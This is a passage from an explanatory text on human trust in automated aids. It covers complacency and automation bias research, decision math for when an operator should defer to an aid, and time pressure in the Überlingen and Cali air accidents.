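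## Complacency, trust and when following the machine is right

A pilot whose fire warnings have all been correct for ten years has some reason to trust the next one. Researchers call an operator complacent when she monitors an automated system less than its actual failure rate and the stakes warrant. Applying this definition requires knowing how much monitoring would have been enough, and much of the dispute about complacency is over whether anyone knows that.

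### Monitoring while busy

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that automation produces complacency. Forty people operated a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They did a tracking task by hand and managed the fuel, while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The participants had to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed.

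For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of the malfunctions, either high or low. For others, it switched between low and high reliability every 10 minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were much worse at detecting its failures than people with the changing one. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference.

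So the participants could see the failures, but stopped seeing them when they had other work to do. The constant condition also included people whose routine performed consistently poorly, so a high success rate can't be the whole explanation. A routine whose performance keeps changing may give people a reason to keep checking it. But the experiment doesn't establish how often a sensible person with two other tasks should have checked.

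Complacency began as an idea about monitoring machines, and automation bias as an idea about taking their advice. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, argue that the two overlap because attention is central to both. An operator who relies on a machine turns her attention to other work. She then misses the failure of an automatic process she is supposed to be watching, or doesn't look at the gauge that contradicts the advice she is receiving.

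Their review found both problems in experts as well as novices. They concluded that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency and that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The second conclusion is too strong if it means training has no effect, because in Skitka's study of crews, teaching students about commission errors reduced how many they made.

### Checking without taking anything in

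If attention is the common cause, we should be able to observe people withdrawing it. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, recorded what people looked at before they accepted a machine's diagnosis. In their first experiment, 56 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a fault set off the alarm, they had to find the cause and order the right repair while keeping up two small side tasks. An aid diagnosed the fault for 42 of them, and the other 14 worked without one.

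The program hid the tank levels, valve flows and history graphs until the student clicked on them, then showed each for 10 seconds, so the researchers could see from the log which readings each student had opened. They had also warned the students who had the aid that it was highly reliable but not perfect, and told them they must check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses in a row and then a wrong one. While it was correct, students who had it diagnosed almost 100% of the faults correctly, compared with about 91% for students without it. When it was wrong, 18 of the 42 students who had it (43%) followed its diagnosis, whereas 13 of the 14 unaided students identified the same fault correctly.

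As the session went on, the students with the aid opened fewer of the readings that were merely helpful but kept opening about 93% of those they needed to confirm a diagnosis, which was a sensible way to save effort. Yet 11 of the 18 who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Students who caught the error spent longer than usual on each reading, while those who missed it did not. They had apparently kept opening the readings but stopped taking in what they showed.

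Time per reading is only indirect evidence of this, so in a second experiment with 88 students the researchers stopped the simulation just after the wrong diagnosis and asked the students what they had seen. Eleven had followed the aid. Six of them had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, and a supervisor who had only the log would have judged them diligent. But four of the five could not correctly recall what was on the screen, and three of those four reported a normal nitrogen flow when it was much lower. Only one student knew about the contradiction and followed the aid anyway, and he could give no clear reason. Eleven people are too few for reliable proportions.

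The second experiment also tested the common belief that automation bias grows with good experience of an aid. Half of the students met a wrong diagnosis right at the start, and half did not. They then received either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before the final wrong one. This is how many followed it:

| | 5 correct diagnoses first | 20 correct diagnoses first | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20%) |
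| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (5%) |

Trust rose as the aid kept being right, but errors did not increase. Six of 44 students followed the wrong diagnosis after 5 correct ones, and 5 of 44 did after 20. The bias may already have been there after training, in which the aid had always been right, or it may take longer than an afternoon to develop. Manzey and colleagues point out that such effects usually build up over months and years at work, while a laboratory study has to produce them in a few hours.

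Students who had seen the aid fail once went on to open 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for the others. Their trust in the aid dropped sharply and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but their checking stayed thorough even as their trust returned. The researchers had warned both groups that the aid could be wrong, so seeing it fail had an effect beyond that of the warning. The difference in errors, 9 students against 2, is statistically significant but rests on very few people. It also does not necessarily mean that the failure cured a bias, because students who saw the aid fail also learned something about how often it fails.

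### How trust becomes calibrated

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals in an uncertain situation that leaves them vulnerable. Reliance is what the person then does, and it does not always match their trust. A pilot who distrusts an aid may follow it because she has no time to do anything else, and the students checked no less after their trust recovered.

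Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the aid is in the situation at hand, not just overall. Suppose a diagnostic aid is right 99% of the time on common faults, which make up 90% of cases, and 60% of the time on rare ones, for an overall rate of about 95%. An operator who expects the aid to be right 95% of the time on every fault is correct about the average but trusts it far too much on rare faults, where she most needs to check.

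People calibrate their trust through feedback, but an operator who accepts advice without checking it may get very little of it. Manzey and colleagues describe a loop in which correct advice raises trust, higher trust reduces checking, and the reduced checking does no harm as long as the aid stays right. The more reliable the aid, the longer the loop can run before anything interrupts it.

A run of successes also proves less than people tend to think. After 20 diagnoses, all correct, an aid's true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 300, it could still be as high as about 1%, which would be far too high for a system that keeps aircraft apart. No single operator sees enough cases to confirm that a very reliable aid is reliable enough, so she has to rely on figures from the maker or the regulator, which may come from conditions unlike hers.

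### The case against calling it complacency

If an aid is reliable, an operator who seldom checks it may be doing her job well. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that researchers should compare an operator's monitoring with the best possible monitoring before they call anyone complacent. Attention is limited, so an operator who keeps checking a source that is almost always right has less time to check less reliable ones.

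An operator who monitors a display as well as possible can still miss failures. If the best plan is to glance at a reliable display every 10 minutes, and a failure shows on it for only one minute, the operator will miss nine such failures out of ten. Moray and Inagaki, quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, object that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when poor design may be at fault.

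A simple model shows how much less checking a better machine deserves. Suppose each check costs *c* in time and neglected work, failures occur at a rate of *λ* per minute, and an unnoticed failure does damage *D* per minute until somebody finds it. If the operator checks every *T* minutes, a failure goes unnoticed for *T*/2 minutes on average, so that

cost per minute = c/T + λDT/2

This cost is lowest when T = √(2c/λD). If the machine fails a hundred times less often, the best interval between checks becomes only ten times longer. An operator who used to check every 15 minutes could reasonably check every two and a half hours, but she would be complacent if she stopped checking altogether. The model assumes that a failure persists and does steady damage. If a failure can kill people within a minute, periodic checks are inadequate and the operator needs an alarm.

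In *Human factors and folk models* (2004), the safety researchers Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel reject the concept of complacency. It is their main example of an everyday explanation that passes for a scientific one. They say that it replaces one label with another instead of breaking the problem down into things researchers can measure, that no evidence could prove it false, and that people easily extend it to situations it was never meant to cover. They would rather study what people do than make uncertain inferences about their states of mind.

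*The danger of losing situation awareness* (2015) criticizes the model that Parasuraman and Manzey proposed in 2010 as circular, which would make it hard to falsify. For example, a pilot is said to have missed a warning because she was complacent, but the evidence for her complacency is that she missed the warning. The criticism repeats an older warning about circularity by the researcher John Flach.

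Accident reports offer critics of the term "complacency" some good examples. According to Aerossurance, Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch classified "complacency and over familiarity" as a factor in 75% of the accidents and incidents involving track workers that it examined from 2005 on. One was a near miss outside Doncaster on 14 May 2015, in which the team itself agreed that complacency had played a part. They had already walked back from the work site once with trains running, nothing had happened, and they assumed they could do the same after lunch. A manager can act on that account, and calling it complacency adds little except a judgement of the team.

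Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of human factors*, later extended the criticism to the common view of people as components of a work system, which they trace to the mechanical analogies of Newton and La Mettrie. Someone who thinks of an operator as a failure detector will take a missed failure to mean that the detector is defective, and may not ask what else the operator was doing at the time.

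### Telling justified reliance from bias

The critics had also attacked the four-stage model of automation, and its developers published a reply defending three related concepts: trust, mental workload and situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is going on around them. They argued that researchers can distinguish these concepts from performance and measure them through behaviour, physiology and people's own ratings. They also argued that the concepts can be falsified. Complacency was not one of the three, so the reply doesn't settle the argument about it.

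The space capsule experiments give better evidence on complacency. Manzey and colleagues first worked out which readings each diagnosis required, drawing on Moray and Inagaki's idea of optimal monitoring. They could then identify complacency from which readings a student opened, regardless of whether the student made an error. This also meant the results could count against complacency as an explanation, and they partly did. In the first experiment, most of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened all the required readings.

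*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) presents another kind of test, a computer simulation based on the principles of artificial neural networks. The simulation reproduces the basic complacency effect, the difference between constant and varying reliability, and the effect of periodically returning control to the operator. Failure to reproduce these findings would have counted against its account of complacency. The critics' point about overuse still holds for accident investigations, which seldom have an independent standard for what the operator should have looked at.

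To decide whether someone's reliance was justified, an investigator would need to know how often the aid fails in that kind of situation, how much time and effort a check would have taken, and how much harm an undetected error could do. She could then work out how much checking was worthwhile and compare that with how much the operator did. The comparison has to include cases in which the aid was right, because almost any reliance looks foolish if she examines only the failures.

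An experiment could go further by changing the conditions. An operator who relies on an aid for good reasons should check more when the aid is more likely to be wrong or the possible harm increases, and less when checking takes more time or effort. If none of these changes affects how much she checks, she is probably acting out of habit. The behaviour of the students with the monitoring aid in the 1999 study is hard to defend in full by this standard, because checking would have taken them away from the tracking task for only a moment.

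### When the operator and the aid disagree

The harder case is an operator who does check, briefly, and gets a different answer from the aid. Suppose there are two options, one right and one wrong, and beforehand each is equally likely to be the right one. The aid is right with probability *a*, the operator's check is right with probability *h*, and their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is right, so

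P(aid right, given disagreement) = a(1 − h) / [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)]

Suppose the aid is right 95% of the time and a quick look 70% of the time. The aid alone is right in 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.285 of all cases, and the operator alone in 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035. The aid is therefore right in 0.285 / 0.320, or about 89% of disagreements. If the operator has time for a full check that is right 99% of the time, the aid is right in only about 16% of them. Over 1,000 decisions, the numbers are:

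| Aid right 95% of the time | Quick look (70%) | Full check (99%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 665 | 940.5 |
| Both wrong | 15 | 0.5 |
| Only the aid right | 285 | 9.5 |
| Only the operator right | 35 | 49.5 |
| Aid's share of disagreements | 89% | 16% |

An operator who stood by her quick look whenever it disagreed with the aid would make 300 errors in 1,000 decisions, compared with 50 if she always followed the aid. After a quick look, she should therefore defer to the aid, even when the evidence she has seen seems to contradict it. After a full check, she should follow her own finding instead, which would leave 10 errors.

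However, once deferring is the right policy, the quick look no longer changes what she does. She makes 50 errors whether she takes the quick look and follows the aid or doesn't look at all. The full check prevents 40 of them. If an organisation cuts the time for each decision until its staff can manage only the quick look, it loses all 40 corrections, even though nobody has become careless or biased. Every decision would still have a human approval on record.

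The 70% is an average over all the pilot's glances, whether conclusive or uninformative. If the aid recommends a runway and she can see lorries parked on it, she is right to refuse, whatever her usual accuracy at a glance. The calculation supports following the aid when she has only a vague sense that something is off and knows that such impressions are often wrong.

A quick look can still be useful if the operator can gain time. In the example, the aid is right in 98% of cases when the quick look matches its advice and 89% when it doesn't, and the 320 disagreements contain 35 of the aid's 50 errors. A crew that can climb away and hold for ten minutes could do so when there is a disagreement, and then make the full check. The quick look has no value only when the crew must choose one of the two options immediately.

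### Shared errors and unequal stakes

The operator's errors and the aid's are often not independent, because both may rely on the same faulty sensor or get the same unusual case wrong. Suppose the quick look is still right 70% of the time, but shares 30 of the aid's 50 errors instead of 15. The aid is now right in 93% of disagreements, so there is even more reason to defer to it. But the look exposes only 20 of the aid's errors instead of 35. If it shares all 50, every disagreement is the operator's mistake, and the look exposes none of the aid's errors.

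Shared errors also make agreement less reassuring. With the full check and independent errors, the operator and the aid are both wrong in about one of every 1,900 agreements. If half of the operator's 10 errors fall on cases that the aid also gets wrong, this rises to about one in 190. Testing the operator's accuracy alone would not reveal the change, because it is still 99%.

So far every error has counted the same. When errors differ in cost, the operator should follow the aid if

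P(aid right) × cost of wrongly rejecting it > P(aid wrong) × cost of wrongly following it

If the operator disagrees with the aid after the quick look, the odds are about 8 to 1 that the aid is right. She should therefore override it only if wrongly following it would be more than 8 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it. If she disagrees with it after the full check, the odds are about 5 to 1 that the aid is wrong, so she should follow it only if wrongly rejecting it would be more than 5 times as bad as wrongly following it.

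This can justify opposite responses to the same aid. If the aid indicates an engine fire and a quick look shows nothing, the crew should still treat the fire as real, because a needless shutdown does much less harm than an ignored fire. If the aid indicates no fire but a quick look suggests one, the aid is still right 89% of the time. Even so, the crew should act on the suspicion if ignoring a fire is more than 8 times as bad as shutting down a healthy engine.

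Both fire examples still assume that the two options are equally likely beforehand, which is unrealistic for rare events. Suppose there is a fire on one flight in 1,000, and the aid is right 95% of the time whether or not there is a fire. It would raise about 50 false alarms for each true one, so only about 2% of its alarms would be real. Aircraft fire warnings are far better than that, but the example shows why an operator can't tell from an aid's overall accuracy how much to trust an alarm. Assuming equal likelihood is more reasonable when two aircraft are about to collide at the same height and one of them has to go up or down.

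### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

Late that evening, a Tupolev Tu-154 of Bashkirian Airlines and a DHL Boeing 757 freighter were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing courses near Überlingen, in southern Germany. The Tupolev had 69 people on board, most of them children on a trip to Spain, and the Boeing had two pilots. Their controller, in Zurich, was working two positions while his colleague rested. Maintenance had disabled the main telephone lines and the visual conflict alert on his screen, and he was busy with a late arrival at another airport.

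The controller noticed the conflict only about 43 seconds before the collision, and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, the collision avoidance system, TCAS, issued commands for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed. On the Tupolev, the co-pilot pointed out the TCAS command to climb, and the commander answered that the controller was telling them to descend. The controller, who did not know about the TCAS commands, repeated his instruction. Both aircraft kept descending and collided at a little under 35,000 feet, killing all 71 people aboard.

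The disagreement rule favours TCAS here. The system measured the other aircraft's distance and height about once a second, while the controller was busy and had a radar picture that updated only every several seconds. If TCAS would be right in 95% of such conflicts and a hurried controller in 70%, the crew should have climbed. These percentages are illustrative because nobody has measured them for that night, but TCAS remains the better choice as long as it is more likely to be right than the controller.

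The formula omits a stronger reason to climb. The TCAS units on two aircraft communicate, so that one crew gets an order to climb and the other an order to descend. The controller's plan was workable when he announced it, because the Tupolev would probably have passed below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level. Seven seconds later it was the wrong plan, because the Boeing's crew now had an order to descend and every reason to obey it. The right choice for each crew depended on what the other did, and TCAS protects both only if both follow it.

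The Tupolev's crew could not fully check the TCAS order. They had 36 seconds after it, and they could not judge from lights in the night sky whether the other aircraft would stay level. The controller also told them the traffic was on their right when it was on their left. Their error was the opposite of automation bias, because they rejected good advice from a machine and followed worse advice from a person. In the team error formula, this error belongs under *v*, the share of right advice that people override, and a campaign against overreliance on machines would have made it more likely.

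The Tupolev's crew had reasons for what they did. The German investigators found that the rules on TCAS at the time were incomplete and partly contradictory. The plane's operations manual described following the controller's instructions as the most important protection against a collision, and it described TCAS as an additional aid. The investigators also blamed the late detection of the conflict and the Zurich managers who tolerated having one controller on duty at night.

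On 31 January 2001, 17 months before the Überlingen collision, two Japan Airlines jets narrowly missed each other off the coast of Japan after one crew followed a controller's mistaken instruction to descend and disregarded a TCAS order to climb. After Überlingen, the International Civil Aviation Organization stated explicitly that pilots must follow a TCAS order when a controller contradicts it. The developers of TCAS later improved how it reverses its orders when one of the two aircraft does not comply.

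Few other aids warrant obedience as strongly as TCAS, which handles a narrow problem, has been tested extensively by engineers, and gives the crew the best evidence available in the time they have. Stall and ground-proximity warnings still take priority over a TCAS order.

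## How lack of time changes the way people check

The Tupolev crew at Überlingen had 36 seconds after the TCAS order, too little time for a full check however diligent they were. Other operators skip checks they have time for because they feel rushed or are busy with something else. Researchers and managers tend to call all of these situations time pressure, but a finding about one may not hold for the others.

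### Four kinds of time pressure

Time pressure depends on both the time available and the time a proper check needs, so their ratio gives a rough measure:

time pressure = time a proper check needs / time available

A check that needs 20 seconds fits easily into 60 (a ratio of time needed to time available of 0.33), barely into 22 (0.91) and not at all into 15 (1.33). There is no agreed ratio at which pressure begins, and a ratio based on the average check can mislead. Suppose nine out of ten checks take 15 seconds and the tenth takes 50, for an average of 18.5. If the operator has 30 seconds for each decision, the ratio is only 0.62, but she runs out of time on one check in ten. The slow checks are probably those in which the evidence conflicts, so they matter most.

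Time can run short for at least four reasons:

| Kind | What limits the time | Example | How the operator could get more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard deadline | Events or equipment | Two aircraft will collide in 36 seconds | Often impossible |
| Felt urgency | The operator's own sense of having to hurry | A crew that is running late rushes its approach | Decide to slow down |
| High workload | Other tasks | A controller works two positions at once | Postpone a task or hand it over |
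| Production quota | A required average rate | A screener has to clear 120 bags an hour | Save time on easy cases, or miss the quota |

The screener has an average of 30 seconds for each bag, so she can spend two minutes on a suspicious one if she saves five seconds on each of 18 others. She couldn't do this under a hard deadline, such as a conveyor that took every bag away after 30 seconds, even though her manager might describe both arrangements as "30 seconds a bag".

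Experiments also mix these kinds. A countdown timer sets a hard deadline and probably makes people feel urgency as well, while a second task adds workload. The 1993 complacency experiment kept participants busy with tracking and fuel management, so it is good evidence about workload but not about the effect of a shorter deadline.

### Shorter searches and the first cue

A crew that sees a low oil pressure message can check it against the oil gauge, the oil temperature, the oil quantity and the other engine's readings. A hurried crew skips some of these checks, most likely the ones that take longest to find. They also stop earlier, as soon as one explanation looks good enough. Aeronautica Civil's *Cali Accident Report* (1996), the Colombian investigation of an airliner crash, cites research finding that stress also narrows people's attention to a few central things. It also cites a finding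 that operators look for evidence that confirms their first explanation and fail to take in what contradicts it, especially when stress and workload are high.

Checking fewer sources gives more weight to whatever the crew saw first. If a crew weighs five sources equally, the first message makes up a fifth of their evidence, but if they stop after two, it makes up half, even though they trust it no more than before. Because a warning system usually supplies the first cue, a crew that is only hurrying can appear biased towards automation.

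Haste is likely to impair some checks more than others. In *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, Mosier (2009) contrasts judging by eye with comparing instruments. An experienced pilot can look out of the window and recognise at once that it is time to descend. But a number on a cockpit screen can mean different things in different modes, so she has to work out step by step whether the displays agree. Mosier argues that this analysis is precise but fragile, because one small slip can ruin the result. Pictorial displays also encourage pilots to judge at a glance what they should analyse.

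### Regional pilots under time pressure

In an experiment published in 2007, Mosier and four colleagues tested how time pressure affects the way pilots search for information. They gave 93 regional airline pilots six scenarios, and the pilots called up information about each problem to reach a diagnosis and a decision. Under time pressure, the pilots searched much less thoroughly and made less accurate diagnoses.

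When information was contradictory, pilots generally responded sensibly by taking longer, looking at more information and double-checking more often. But contradictory information also made time pressure more harmful. A proper check takes longer when there is a contradiction to resolve, so the same time limit is more likely to cut it short.

The pilots' confidence in a diagnosis was unrelated to whether it was correct, and pilots who had looked at less information tended to be more confident. This may be because a longer search turns up more contradictions, or because pilots who already feel sure stop looking. Either way, a captain who asks "Are you sure?" learns little about whether the first officer has checked enough.

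The researchers also varied whether the initial information came from an automated system or another source. To their surprise, the source did not affect anything they measured. If hurried pilots deferred to machines in particular, an automated first message should have shortened the search more than a message from another source.

Finding no difference doesn't prove that pilots treat the two sources alike. The scenarios also made searching for information the main task, whereas a pilot in flight has to interrupt another task to search, which may be when automation bias is strongest. Still, the finding suggests that hurried pilots favour the first cue, whatever its source. In an automated cockpit, that alone would often make them follow the machine more.

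### Evidence and thresholds

Psychologists explain early stopping more exactly with evidence accumulation models. Evans and Wagenmakers (2020), in *Evidence Accumulation Models*, describe these as the dominant models of fast decisions over several decades. In these models, evidence for each option builds up at some rate until the evidence for one option reaches a threshold, and the person chooses that option.

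Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues, in *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*, applied a version of this model to air traffic control. Their participants judged whether two aircraft would come too close, which controllers call a conflict. In the model, evidence for "conflict" and evidence for "no conflict" build up separately, and the first to reach its threshold decides the answer. Leaving aside the time it takes to see the display and press a key,

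time to reach the threshold = (threshold − starting level) / rate

People who require more evidence before deciding answer more slowly but more accurately. Someone in a hurry can settle for less evidence, and this is often reasonable, because even a perfect answer is useless after the deadline.

Advice can affect the race between answers in two ways. It can slow the build-up of evidence for the opposite answer, in which case the person still needs evidence from the display to reach a decision. Or it can count directly as evidence for the recommended answer, and if this effect is strong enough, the advice can trigger a response by itself.

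In a hypothetical case, the aircraft will conflict but the aid wrongly reports that they won't. Evidence for "conflict" starts at zero and builds at 25 units a second. Evidence for "no conflict" starts at 20 and builds at 15 units a second. A careful person has a threshold of 100 and a hurried one 60. The wrong advice either slows "conflict" to 20 units a second or speeds "no conflict" up to 25.

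| Wrong advice | Threshold | "Conflict" reaches it after | "No conflict" reaches it after | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 (careful) | 4.0 s | 5.3 s | Right |
| None | 60 (hurried) | 2.4 s | 2.7 s | Right |
| Slows "conflict" | 100 (careful) | 5.0 s | 5.3 s | Right |
| Slows "conflict" | 60 (hurried) | 3.0 s | 2.7 s | Wrong |
| Speeds up "no conflict" | 100 (careful) | 4.0 s | 3.2 s | Wrong |
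| Speeds up "no conflict" | 60 (hurried) | 2.4 s | 1.6 s | Wrong |

Without advice, the hurried person answers 1.6 seconds sooner than the careful person and is still right, but only narrowly, because the wrong answer starts ahead and the right one has less time to catch up. Advice that slows the right answer delays the careful person by one second and makes the hurried person answer wrongly. Advice that counts directly as evidence misleads both, and both answer sooner than they would without it.

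The race in this example is deliberately close. If the display made the conflict more obvious, the right answer could win in every row. In the full model, starting levels and rates also vary randomly between decisions, so a lower threshold makes errors more likely, not certain.

If advice adds directly to the total for an answer, a person can reach that answer without taking in anything from the display. In this example, the advice adds 10 units a second to "no conflict", which would raise its total from 20 to the careful threshold in 8 seconds, or to the hurried threshold in 4. If the advice only slows the opposite answer, neither total changes until she looks at the aircraft.

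### Detecting conflicts with an imperfect aid

Strickland and colleagues had 24 people (psychology students and local volunteers) judge 2,400 pairs of aircraft each, with 8 seconds for each pair. For half of the pairs, participants had an aid that was right 90% of the time.

Participants were 94% accurate when the advice was right and 73% accurate when it was wrong, compared with 89% on similar pairs without the aid. In terms of the earlier team error formula, they accepted 27% of the wrong advice and overrode 6% of the right advice. Their total error rate was therefore about 8%, lower than the aid's 10% and the unaided participants' 11%.

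Right advice did not speed people up. Their correct answers took an average of 2.08 seconds with it and 2.03 without. But when they correctly rejected wrong advice, they took 2.48 seconds, compared with 2.02 for similar pairs without the aid. We would expect this pattern if advice mainly slows the opposite answer, and in the fitted model that effect was much larger than the direct one. People who gained more from right advice also tended to lose more from wrong advice (a correlation of 0.79).

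The researchers gave participants a reason to be careful by reducing their bonus nine times as much for accepting wrong advice as for rejecting right advice. They warned participants that the penalty for accepting wrong advice was much greater but didn't give the figure. Advice may influence people's answers more directly when that penalty is smaller.

People may also count an aid's advice directly as evidence when the aid is more accurate. *Automated decision aids* (Strickland, Boag and colleagues, 2022) compared an aid that was right 75% of the time with one that was right 95% of the time. The 75% aid had smaller effects on people's choices and response times, and they trusted it less. According to the model, people counted the 95% aid's advice directly as evidence, but used the 75% aid mainly as an adviser, without counting its advice in this way.

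Strickland, Loft and their co-authors also found that people who relied more on this direct route reported trusting the aid more. They suggest that trust changes how advice enters people's decisions. The correlation is consistent with that, but people may also come to trust an aid because they have relied on it without trouble. In the study with the 90% aid, trust was not significantly related to how much the advice helped or hurt, but a study of 24 people could have missed a relation.

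The greater influence of the 95% aid is not necessarily a bias, since the earlier disagreement calculation also favours deferring to a very accurate aid after a quick look. But an operator who lets the advice trigger her answer may not have taken that look, and then she can't catch even an obvious mistake.

These results provide little evidence about time pressure. In the study with the 90% aid, people typically answered in about two of the eight seconds they had, and they failed to answer on only 0.17% of trials. Strickland and colleagues inferred that imperfect aids could be undesirable under high time pressure, because wrong advice slows correct responses, but they didn't compare different time limits. *Modelling how humans use decision aids in simulated air traffic control* mentions earlier work that applied the model to time pressure in conflict detection, but the studies with aids instead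 varied whether people had advice or how reliable it was.

The claim that a shorter time limit would let advice drive more decisions is therefore an inference. The model makes it plausible because advice alone can more easily reach a lower threshold. But time pressure might also change how much people take in from the display, or whether they read the advice at all. A direct test would need an aid of fixed reliability and several time limits, including some too short for a full check.

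### Recovering from a mistake

Participants in the conflict-detection task learned immediately when they were wrong, then moved on to the next pair. Pilots have to notice their own mistakes, work out what caused them and correct them while the aircraft keeps flying. Nikolic and Sarter (2007), in *Flight Deck Disturbance Management*, studied how 12 airline pilots did this. Each flew a one-hour simulator scenario with a second pilot working with the researchers. The scenario included three challenging tasks and events involving the automation that were likely to lead to mistakes.

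The researchers compared what the pilots did with an ideal sequence of steps, and the pilots seldom followed it. They often noticed a problem late and rarely diagnosed it. Many used inefficient, general-purpose fixes, and they relied on high levels of automation to deal with the consequences of an error.

Nikolic and Sarter give two reasons for the lack of diagnosis: the pilots had gaps in their knowledge of the automation, and time was critical. The study can't show how much each contributed, but gaps in knowledge increase time pressure even when the deadline stays the same. A pilot who knows why the computer changed course may need five seconds to confirm it, while one who doesn't may need several minutes with a manual.

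Skipping the diagnosis can be the right choice. If an aircraft is descending towards a hill, its crew should climb first and find out why later. But going back to the same computer to fix the problem is dangerous if they still don't understand the cause.

### The crash near Cali, 20 December 1995

American Airlines flight 965, a Boeing 757, left Miami about two hours late and approached Cali, Colombia, at night through a valley between mountains up to 14,000 feet high. The captain wanted to hurry, apparently to protect the cabin crew's rest time. The crew expected to fly past the airport and land on runway 01 from the south, and had already entered that approach in the flight management computer, which stores the route and can steer the aircraft along it.

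Just under five minutes before the crash, the controller offered the captain and first officer runway 19, which they could reach by flying straight ahead. They agreed in four seconds. The first officer said, "We'll have to scramble to get down," and added that they could do it.

To use the new runway safely, the pilots had to find and study another chart, enter the approach in the computer, compare the chart with the computer's data, check radio frequencies and headings, and recalculate their speeds and heights. They also had to descend faster because they had less distance left. They reached Tulua, the beacon where the approach began, about a minute after accepting the new runway. Aeronautica Civil concluded that they didn't have enough time to prepare, and that they did several necessary steps badly or not at all.

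An earlier computer entry made this harder. When the controller cleared the flight to Cali and asked for a report at Tulua, the captain entered a direct route to the Cali beacon. This removed Tulua and every other point in between from the displayed route, and the crew flew past Tulua without realising.

The captain also asked to fly direct to Rozo, a beacon near the runway. The chart identified Rozo by the letter R. Typing R into the computer produced a list of 12 beacons, nearest first, but Rozo wasn't among them because the database stored it only under its full name. The first was Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá about 130 miles away. One of the pilots selected it and executed the change without checking it or getting the other's agreement, although the airline required both.

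Combining the times in the Colombian report with those in the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1996) gives this sequence, counting back from the end of the recording:

| Time left | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 min 0 s | The captain mentions his direct route to Cali, which has removed Tulua |
| 4 min 50 s | The crew begins the four-second exchange about runway 19 |
| 3 min 45 s | The aircraft passes Tulua and begins to turn left, towards Romeo |
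| 2 min 39 s | The first officer asks where they are |
| 2 min 7 s | The aircraft has turned to an easterly heading, and the first officer starts a turn back to the right |
| 12 s | The ground-proximity warning sounds |

The aircraft descended throughout the turns. By the time it headed back towards the runway, a mountain was in the way. Meanwhile, the captain kept trying to find Tulua in the computer, although it was now behind them.

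The crew began to climb within 2 seconds of the ground warning, but neither pilot noticed that the speedbrakes were still up. These are panels on the wings that they had raised to descend faster. The NTSB estimated that if the pilots had lowered the speedbrakes one second after starting the climb, the aircraft would have been 150 feet higher where it hit the trees and might have cleared the ridge. The crash killed 159 of the 163 people on board.

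### Haste, data design or automation bias

All four kinds of time pressure affected the flight. The late departure and the crew's rest requirements resembled a production quota, the captain felt he had to hurry, and the runway change added work. The only hard deadline was the time left before the aircraft reached the mountain, and the crew didn't know about it until the last 12 seconds. They had been hurrying to descend in time to land on runway 19, but they could have refused that runway or climbed and started again. The aircraft still had about 16,700 pounds of fuel, enough for well over an hour at the rate it had been burning fuel.

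Aeronautica Civil called the pressure "self-induced" and named it as the main reason for the unchecked change of course. As a possible explanation for the two experienced pilots' choice, it cited the psychologist Gary Klein's account of how experts under pressure recognise a situation and act on the first response that fits. Both pilots had probably accepted shorter approaches before and landed safely. Such a quick decision becomes dangerous when the situation changes and nobody reconsiders it, and the recording contains no sign that either pilot reconsidered.

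The evidence on the database is the strongest because investigators could reproduce the problem by typing R into a simulator, where they found Romeo but not Rozo. A pilot who picked the nearest beacon with the right letter was making a reasonable assumption, especially since the chart and the database came from the same company. An unhurried pilot could have made the same mistake but would have had more time to discover it.

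The evidence that this error was automation bias is mixed. A pilot selected Romeo and the computer steered to it without having recommended it, so in this respect the error resembles the mistaken descent setting near Strasbourg. But a list with the nearest beacon first works much like a recommendation, and the pilot accepted it without using other evidence. In simulator tests, once R was selected but before anyone executed the change, the map showed a dashed line running off its edge towards the east-northeast. Looking at the map would have taken a second or two, less time than comparing the coordinates.

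The crew's later reliance on the computer fits the definition better. They kept asking it for Tulua instead of going back to their charts and basic radio navigation. Aeronautica Civil thought the captain probably assumed he was using the computer wrongly and that the confusion would clear up if he kept trying, as it usually did. His training had taught him that the computer either worked or failed completely, and its screens were working.

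Dividing the blame by percentage among haste, data design and automation bias makes little sense, because removing any one of them might have prevented the crash, so their shares would add up to more than 100%. If the crew had kept to runway 01, they would probably have had no reason to enter R. If R had brought up Rozo, the aircraft would not have turned towards Bogotá. If a pilot had looked at the map before executing the change, he could have caught the error despite the hurry and the misleading list.

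The cockpit recording documents the pilots' haste, and the simulator tests establish the database problem, but the evidence for automation bias is weaker. Showing it would require knowing what the pilots looked at and believed, and the flight recorder didn't even store which map settings they had selected.

The two pilots had probably been taught about this danger, but the training did not protect them. A recent American Airlines course, attended by well over 95% of the airline's pilots, had used a 1992 accident in which a Thai Airways crew flew into a mountain near Kathmandu while trying to work out their position from the flight computer.

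## Whether haste makes people accept more wrong advice

Researchers can test whether hurried people rely more on a computer aid by giving the same aid to people who have plenty of time and to people who have little. The Cali crash can't show whether its pilots would have relied less on their computer with more time, because nobody can rerun the approach. Several groups have run such experiments since 2009, mostly with students or volunteers who had to find or compare things in pictures.

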